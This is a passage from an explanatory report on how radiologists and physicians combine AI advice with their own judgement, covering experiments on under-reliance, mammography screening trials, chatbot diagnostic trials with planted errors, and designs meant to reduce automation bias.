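which is a probability of 14/15, or about 93%. This might be roughly right if the radiologist relied on the patient's cough and the AI relied on the image. But if both estimates rest on the same white patch in the lung, multiplying twice counts the patch twice. When the AI has already taken account of everything the radiologist noticed, the right answer stays near 70%.

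A radiologist who weighed evidence perfectly couldn't do worse on average after seeing the AI's estimate, because they could always ignore it. If radiologists do worse with the AI for some range of its estimates, they must be combining its estimates with their other evidence incorrectly.

### The experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared professional radiologists with this ideal. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospitals and estimated the probability of each possible finding. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, also produced probabilities. Before starting, the radiologists read about its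 accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

Each radiologist worked with and without the AI, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. One group of 159 read different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The experiment therefore had readings made without the AI to compare against, which several of the experiments with planted errors lacked.

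Most chest conditions have no definitive test that every patient receives, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to read all the cases. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those specialists, who could be wrong. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

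The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. When radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own were 18.3% closer to them, but on average no closer to the specialists' answers. Reading with the AI also took about 4% longer. Clinical history did reduce the average distance from the specialists' answers, by 4.0%, which shows that radiologists could use new information and that they had some the AI lacked.

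On average, AI help barely changed radiologists' accuracy, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. AI help also improved accuracy in cases where radiologists had been unsure on their own, and reduced it where they had been highly confident that a finding was absent.

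Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same radiologists on all 15 findings for which the AI gave estimates. When their answers were scored as yes or no, they were 90.09% accurate without the AI and 90.61% accurate with it. Even if that gain of about half a percentage point is real, it is small given that the AI outperformed most of the radiologists.

### Two errors in combining the evidence

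Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect and which is a form of under-reliance. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. To measure these errors, the researchers fitted the formula

log(odds with AI) = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds),

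where L is the number by which the AI's evidence multiplies the odds. An ideal reader would have b and d both equal to 1, with L including only what the AI adds to the reader's own evidence. The version that best matched the radiologists' answers had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it calculated L as if the two sources were independent.

The table applies these weights to the invented pneumonia case, where the radiologist alone would say 60% and the starting probability is 20%.

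| AI's estimate | Right answer if the evidence is independent | Right answer if the AI's estimate already covers the radiologist's evidence | Answer from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 5% | 49% |
| 40% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| 70% | 93% | 70% | 72% |

The middle row shows how an uncertain AI prediction can do harm. An estimate of 40% is twice the starting probability, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence becomes more confident of pneumonia. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same white patch the radiologist saw, the radiologist should lower their own estimate of 60%. In the bottom row, the two errors happen to cancel out if the evidence overlaps completely.

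Agarwal and colleagues checked this explanation by grouping the radiologists' unaided estimates according to how it predicted the AI's estimate would change them. In 22.5% of cases, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction. In these cases, seeing the AI's estimate increased the average error by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, whereas an ideal reader would have reduced it by 8.5. In 25.1% of cases, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the other 52.4%, where overshooting was possible, the error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by the share of cases in each group, these changes almost exactly offset one another.

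The radiologists may have reasoned soundly, since someone who is unsure how accurate an AI is has good reason to give it little weight. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had mistaken beliefs about the AI. The radiologists got no feedback on their answers that could have helped them correct such beliefs.

Radiologists can give the AI little weight and still follow as much wrong advice as they did in the experiments. As in the pathology experiment, a small shift is enough to change a yes-or-no answer when someone is near the dividing line. In several of the radiology experiments, the advice was also a firm diagnosis or category, which leaves less room for partial adjustment than a probability does.

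### The case for giving each image to a person or a machine

If radiologists gain little from seeing the AI's estimate, a hospital might do better to divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's estimate to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. They put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 per patient. They inferred from the radiologists' choices about follow-up that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

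How best to divide images between the AI and radiologists depends on the cost of missing a cloudy area in the lungs. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should read almost every image, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should read 51% of the images, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate. The most accurate division led to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read everything alone, and it saved $4.90 per patient in reading time.

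The AI did well alone when it was confident that a finding was absent. In those cases radiologists improved with its help but still did worse than the AI. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than it was, and they did better without seeing its estimate. A radiologist with the AI was therefore the best choice for few images. By the same calculation, it would be the best choice for many more if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

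Nobody has yet tested this division of work with these radiologists. The calculation assumes that they would read a set of difficult X-rays just as they read a mixed set, but they may read a case differently if they know it was sent to them because the AI's result was uncertain. The calculation also considers only one finding at a time. An X-ray that the AI clears of cloudy areas may still show a broken rib, and someone would have to check for that, which would remove much of the saving.

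### Why experience predicts the benefit poorly

Hospitals might prefer to give the AI only to the radiologists it helps. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for ways to identify them among 140 participants in the same experiment. They measured how much the AI changed each radiologist's average error across 15 findings, on a 100-point scale. The changes ranged from a 1.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the AI could noticeably change a radiologist's rank among colleagues.

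Years of practice, a specialty in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI help, alone or combined. Yu and colleagues used all three to split the radiologists into two groups. The group predicted to benefit less gained 0.09 points, and the group predicted to benefit more gained 0.07. A perfect predictor would have split them into a group that lost 0.36 points and one that gained 0.47.

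This is consistent with the evidence from brain scans that experience protects against false marks, because Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong advice. An expert may be much harder to mislead than a novice but gain no more overall, because right advice also helps the expert less. Suppose right advice adds 15 points for a novice and wrong advice subtracts 40, while for an expert, right advice adds 7 and wrong advice subtracts 8. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the novice gains 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 40 = 4 points on average, and the expert gains 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 8 = 4 points.

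Radiologists who did poorly alone did not reliably gain more from AI either. Yu and colleagues tested this by measuring skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false link, because luck on the unaided cases affected both measures. For example, suppose two radiologists both have a true average error of 10 points, but by luck one averages 12 on the unaided cases and the other 8. If both then average 10 with a useless AI, the first seems to have improved by 2 points and the second to have worsened by 2.

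The size of the AI's own error predicted whether it helped. When its estimate was within 20 points of the specialists' average, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by 16.8 points. If all advice were either that good or that bad, the AI would need to be within 20 points in 16.8/(0.7 + 16.8), or 96%, of cases to avoid raising radiologists' average error. Misses of more than 80 points were very rare (371 assessments, against 176,130 within 20 points), but smaller misses also did harm. Estimates that were too low did less harm than estimates that were too high by the same amount.

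Martin found a clearer pattern by considering radiologists' accuracy together with their calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally calibrated radiologists, the less accurate gained more from the AI. Better-calibrated radiologists also gained more than others who were equally accurate, perhaps because they had a better sense of when they needed help. Accuracy one standard deviation lower was associated with a benefit 0.7 percentage points larger, and calibration one standard deviation better with a benefit 0.5 points larger. The calibration result is fragile, as it just missed significance when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight, and neither result was significant in a subsample of 140.

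### Cancers the computer did not mark

Concern about omission errors in mammography dates from computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots for a reader to check. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 people read 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output. Thirty of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the output was wrong for half. Another 19 people later read the same sets without the software and found significantly more of the cancers.

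The difference was largest for cancers that the software had failed to mark, which is the result Bernstein and colleagues cite. An aid that fails to mark half of the cancers does harm overall unless a correct mark helps at least as much as a missing mark hurts, so an overall loss is not surprising. The two groups also consisted of different people, so some of the gap may reflect differences in skill.

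Eye-tracking studies have since examined whether marks draw attention away from the rest of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without a commercial AI. The radiologists' gaze settled on 9.5% of the breast area with the AI, compared with 11.1% without it. They looked at the region of a tumour for 5.4 seconds with the AI and 4.4 without it. Their AUC was 0.97 with the AI and 0.93 without it.

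For these readers, looking at less of the breast was associated with better results overall. A narrower search saves effort when the AI has marked the tumour, but it may lead readers to miss a tumour the AI has not marked. Because few tumours go unmarked, overall results could improve even if readers miss more of those.

AI marks can widen a radiologist's search instead of narrowing it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tested three radiologists on 180 chest X-rays with boxes simulating AI marks. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists found it sooner but then spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at more of the lungs. The researchers did not analyse eye movements for nodules the boxes missed.

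The three radiologists differed sharply in how often they found nodules that the AI left unmarked. In 12 X-rays with an unmarked nodule and no other mark, one radiologist's accuracy fell from 66.7% without the AI display to 16.7% with it, while the other two did slightly better with the display. That radiologist was also by far the fastest, with a median of about 5 seconds per image against 13 or more for the others, and went along with the display in 94.6% of all cases. The same radiologist's accuracy on correctly marked nodules was 99.0%, so a hospital that tested only those cases would have rated this reader the best of the three.

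### The MASAI screening trial

The strongest evidence in favour of AI help comes from MASAI, a trial in routine screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for examinations scored 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas.

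Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. Readings fell because few examinations needed a second radiologist. If 100 of 1,000 women have a score of 10 and only their examinations are read twice, radiologists make 900 + 2 × 100 = 1,100 readings instead of 2,000.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so radiologists can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. These include tumours that radiologists overlooked and tumours that grew quickly after the screening. The table gives the results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity,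 and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a normal result.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
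| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The true rate with AI could be from 35% lower to 18% higher, which met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The rise in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%.

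Some of the extra cancers may have needed no treatment, or may have been caught at the next screening anyway. The panel still thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which doctors want to find early.

MASAI tested a whole system of reading, so it does not show that the radiologists in the laboratory studies would have resisted wrong advice in real life. Laboratory studies compare the same radiologist with and without the AI, whereas MASAI compared one or two radiologists using the AI with two working without it. The AI's score also determined which scans a second radiologist read, so part of the benefit did not depend on how any individual radiologist combined the AI's estimate with their own.

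Low scores could still have made single readers less careful, causing them to miss visible tumours. Those misses would later have appeared as interval cancers, and the total number of these cancers did not rise. But better detection among women with high scores could have offset extra misses among women with low ones. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare interval cancers between the trial's groups at each level of risk, using scores for the control group that its radiologists never saw.

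### Other results from live use

Evidence from other screening programmes is weaker but mostly similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports a German study of 463,094 women in which cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences in the women, the radiologists or the equipment could explain part of the gain.

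Pooled results are less favourable. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screenings. The cancer detection rate with AI was 1.01 times the rate with two radiologists, which is no detectable change, and recalls did not change either. Many programmes would still welcome that result if AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload, because breast radiologists are scarce. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, reports that only one randomized trial has shown an increase in detection. That trial tested one AI system in one country.

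A programme can also use AI without showing its output to the radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. The AI could not distract or falsely reassure the radiologists during their first reading, although it could still influence the discussion.

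An aid that leaves radiologists' overall accuracy unchanged in one hospital may raise or lower it in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%, counting cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. When the researchers ran the AI on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset the score at which it flags a case because the images differed so much from the earlier ones.

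Outside mammography, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. They rejected 30% of its flags at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate did not change.

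The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned the flags were usually right, or that they checked them less carefully as their workload grew. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether the AI or the radiologist was right. The stable death rate suggests there was no large harm, but a modest rise in missed clots or unnecessary treatment might not change it noticeably.

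## Wrong chatbot advice to doctors and what counts as automation bias

The aids in the radiology studies mostly gave a mark, a category or a probability. A chatbot can also explain in fluent prose why a diagnosis fits. The explanation gives a doctor something to check, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the second effect as plausible, but none of the studies it reviewed tested it directly. Researchers have tested how wrong chatbot advice affects doctors' diagnoses, but they disagree about whether the results show automation bias.

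### The trial in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in the journal NEJM AI. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could use conventional sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o.

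Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's public record, LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Physicians listed their three leading diagnoses for each case, the findings for and against each one, their final choice and up to three next steps. The scoring plan in the trial's registration, LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for each part, so a physician with the wrong final diagnosis could still earn a reasonable score. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

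| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| Accuracy of the final choice | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

The adjusted gaps come from a statistical model that accounts for other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each, chance can easily put stronger doctors in one group. If the physicians who got flawed advice would otherwise have scored 2.4 points higher than the control group, the raw gap of 11.6 points would understate the effect, and the adjusted gap would be 14.0 points.

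Both gaps are averages over all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the adjusted drop on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only those who read it, it lowered their scores on those cases by about 28 / 0.7 = 40 points. This estimate is rough because physicians who noticed one error may have grown suspicious of good advice too, in which case some of the drop came from the cases without errors.

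### What the 14 points compare

The trial's control group had ChatGPT's correct answers, so the 14-point gap combines the benefit of correct advice with any harm from wrong advice, as in the experiments by Gaube and Dratsch. In a talk notice, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi (2026) describes the gap as a drop relative to unassisted physicians, but the trial had no unassisted group.

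An earlier trial by the same team shows how much the missing baseline could matter. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians with AI training diagnosed cases with or without a chatbot. They scored 71.4% with it and 42.6% without it, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). If the physicians in the later trial would also have scored about 43% alone, they did much better with advice that was wrong in half the cases than they would have with none. The physicians were different and the cases may have been harder, so this comparison is only a reason for caution.

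In experiments that also measure unaided performance, wrong AI advice lowers accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, even when the AI gave visual explanations.

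### Whether the source of the error matters

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that any wrong information may cause the same drop in physicians' performance, whoever gives it. A physician who reads a plausible but mistaken diagnosis in a senior colleague's referral letter might do just as badly. Nobody in Qazi's trial received the same errors from a human, so the results fit this explanation as well as they fit automation bias.

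The trial's registration treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. That makes sense if the term covers any error people make by following automated advice. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as relying too heavily on a machine while discounting information that contradicts it. To show automation bias in that sense, researchers need evidence that physicians gave the chatbot more weight than it deserved, which they can't get from the number of errors alone.

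The best evidence for the objection is Gaube and colleagues' finding that wrong advice on chest X-rays misled physicians about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist. In other studies, people have judged advice more harshly when it was labeled as a machine's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalized machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate.

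A chatbot can differ from a colleague in writing style as well as in label. In experiments on online health information, *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that people trusted text more when it was labelled as coming from a human professional than from an AI. But they also trusted text written by a language model more than text written by a human, regardless of the label. A chatbot's style may therefore increase trust even though its label reduces it. Humans wrote all the advice in Gaube's experiment, so the experiment could not detect an effect of style.

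### A trial that could separate the explanations

A trial that randomly assigns physicians to five groups could settle the dispute about labels. Four groups would receive advice that is either right or wrong and labelled as coming from either an AI or a colleague, with the same wording under both labels. The fifth group would receive no advice. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses in two invented sets of results.

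| Condition | If the source makes no difference | If the AI label adds to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70 | 70 |
| Right advice, "colleague" | 85 | 80 |
| Right advice, "AI" | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong advice, "colleague" | 50 | 62 |
| Wrong advice, "AI" | 50 | 50 |

A trial that compared only right and wrong AI advice would find a gap of 85 − 50 = 35 points in both columns. Adding the group with no advice would show that wrong advice lowers accuracy by 70 − 50 = 20 points. This difference measures harm, but it is also the same in both columns.

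Researchers have to compare the AI label with the colleague label to tell the columns apart. In the first column, the difference between the labels is zero when the advice is wrong, so physicians were no more vulnerable to a machine's error than to a colleague's. In the second column, the difference is 62 − 50 = 12 points. Of the 20-point harm, 8 points would have occurred with a colleague's advice too, and the AI label added the other 12.

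The right advice matters as well, because it shows whether physicians follow the AI more in general. If R and W are accuracy with right and wrong advice, the extra influence of the AI label is

(R_AI − W_AI) − (R_colleague − W_colleague).

In the second column, the difference is 35 − 18 = 17 points, with 12 points from extra harm and 5 from extra help. Whether this is a bias depends on what physicians have been told. If they believe the AI is more accurate than the colleague, they have good reason to give it more weight. The trial should therefore describe both sources as equally accurate, as Gaube and colleagues did.

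Such a trial would have to be much larger than Qazi's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point difference, researchers would need about

2.8² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.12² ≈ 264

diagnoses made with wrong advice under each label, and more if each physician's answers tend to resemble one another. Qazi's trial had 22 physicians with three flawed cases each, or 66 such diagnoses. To test the effect of a chatbot's style, researchers would also need to vary who wrote the advice.

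### Two verdicts on the same answers

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about automation bias even when they know how doctors answered without AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They first answered alone, then could revise after seeing the answer from CORA, an AI system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

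In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these (64.6%). Chanda and colleagues conclude that this was not automation bias, because they would expect biased physicians to follow almost all wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias whenever a pathologist gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one, so they would have counted the other 17 cases.

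Physicians were far more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their answer in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no citation supported CORA. This fits the idea that physicians respond to apparent evidence and not just to a machine's advice. But Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think the citation supported it.

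### Why the distinction matters for remedies

Warning doctors about AI in particular makes sense if wrong advice misleads them more when it is labelled as AI. But if a colleague's error would mislead them just as much, the warning might do little except make them doubt good advice. In that case, a hospital might do better to have doctors make their own diagnosis before seeing any advice, or look for findings that contradict the advice they receive. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly to a language model's explanation when they saw it before forming their own judgement.

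The physicians in Qazi's trial had been trained to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically, but many still followed wrong ones. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same team, reports that attaching accuracy ratings to individual answers raised scores by 7.6 points. But a sign that a particular answer is doubtful could help under either explanation.

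A patient who gets the wrong drug because of a chatbot's advice is harmed just as much if the doctor would also have believed a colleague. A chatbot can also repeat the same mistake to doctors in many hospitals, so its errors could do more damage in total than a person's, even if doctors are no more likely to believe them.

### Trials with stronger models

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting a chatbot's good advice, and they lose more by doing so now that models have improved. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial with 50 physicians, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 2 points higher than those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians.

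Newer trials show clearer benefits, but physicians using AI still tend to do worse than the AI alone. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with an AI, depending on how they worked with it, while the AI alone scored 90%.

Bentegeac and colleagues tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases with 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Participants without AI were correct in 37.2% of cases, those with AI in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%. Before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, the group with AI had been right in only 25.4% of cases, perhaps because they put less effort into an answer they expected to revise. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the benefit better than comparing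 the AI group's answers before and after the suggestion.

Most of the lost accuracy came from under-reliance. When participants were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases and left it wrong in the other 93. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Harmful switches were therefore rare, but this doesn't show that participants usually resisted wrong advice, because the 69 seem to include all of the group's initially correct answers, and GPT-5 may have agreed with many of them.

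In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since expanded), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians questions that doctors would normally send to a specialist. Each physician wrote treatment plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4 and with any tool they liked. Physicians did better when they had access to AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 often left out good recommendations it had given them, and sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

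### Whether doctors now make the model less accurate

An essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla in JAMA, summarized in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), argues that human oversight is likely to make care worse once an AI is consistently better than physicians. It cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that the combination of a person and an AI improved on people alone when people were better than the AI, but was less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI. One runs Curai Health, and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI.

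The trials with GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 support the claim for written cases. They do not show that patients would do better without a doctor, because someone had already gathered the facts for each case and left out most of the irrelevant ones. Wu and colleagues also graded the plans strictly, often counting a step as missing if the plan only implied it, so some physicians may have lost points for steps they would have taken in practice.

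Physicians also knew things that the models missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they had used it. In the kidney trial, participants would have been right in about 90% of cases if they had recognized every correct suggestion and otherwise answered as they did, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Nobody could be expected to recognize them all, but the gap shows how much a doctor could add to a better model by using its advice well.

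Checking a chatbot's statements would not be enough to catch all its severe errors. Across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Qazi's team planted flawed information, which a physician could compare with the patient's description. But when a chatbot leaves out a test, the doctor has no wrong statement to notice and has to think of the test unprompted.

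## Which changes to the aid or its use reduce errors

Hospitals, courts and software designers can change who uses an aid, when they see its advice, what accompanies the advice and how hard it is to reject. A change that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice, so its effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the aid is right. For example, a change that raises accuracy by 20 percentage points when the aid is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the aid is right will improve overall accuracy if the aid is right less than 80% of the time, and reduce it if the aid is right more often than that.

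### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three with an AI aid. They expected people who had thought about a case themselves to be better at noticing when the AI's advice did not fit it.

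The 199 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested substitutes, with estimates of how well each would do. In two conditions, participants saw all of this immediately. In three others, they had to do something first:

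- make their own choice, which they could then revise
- wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image
- click a button to ask for the suggestion.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient, including those who worked without the AI. The last column is calculated from the other two and the AI's 75% accuracy.

| Condition | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
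|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forcing step | 57% | 27% | 67% |

The forcing steps more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people without the AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the steps seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. With a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right, forcing would lower overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 79% of the time. The 79% figure is rough, since a five-point loss could easily be due to chance.

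Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three steps, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. They also found that participants who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose the design users said they preferred could therefore end up with more over-reliance.

The steps may also help some people more than others. On the full task, which included finding the best substitute, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Others went from 3% to 6%, not a significant change. But both groups improved about equally at picking out the right ingredient, so this inequality may be limited to harder tasks.

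Other studies give mixed evidence on having people decide before they see the aid's advice. This order gave the best results in Green and Chen's second experiment, where feedback on outcomes gave the worst, but it made little difference to Pesapane's radiologists. Deciding first can also lead people to keep a wrong answer. Participants in the kidney trial kept more than half of their wrong answers after GPT-5 had suggested the right diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards.

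### When only disagreement takes effort

Buçinca's forcing steps took effort whether or not the person then accepted the advice. Many workplaces instead require extra effort only from people who reject it. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason when they overrode the recommendation, and hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to close some high-scoring cases.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of requiring people to correct the AI suggestions they reject. Each of 2,784 online workers checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. For example, a worker might see a company's emissions for 2020 given as 533, "according to the AI", and have to say whether this was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to enter the right figure whenever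 they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to mark it as incorrect.

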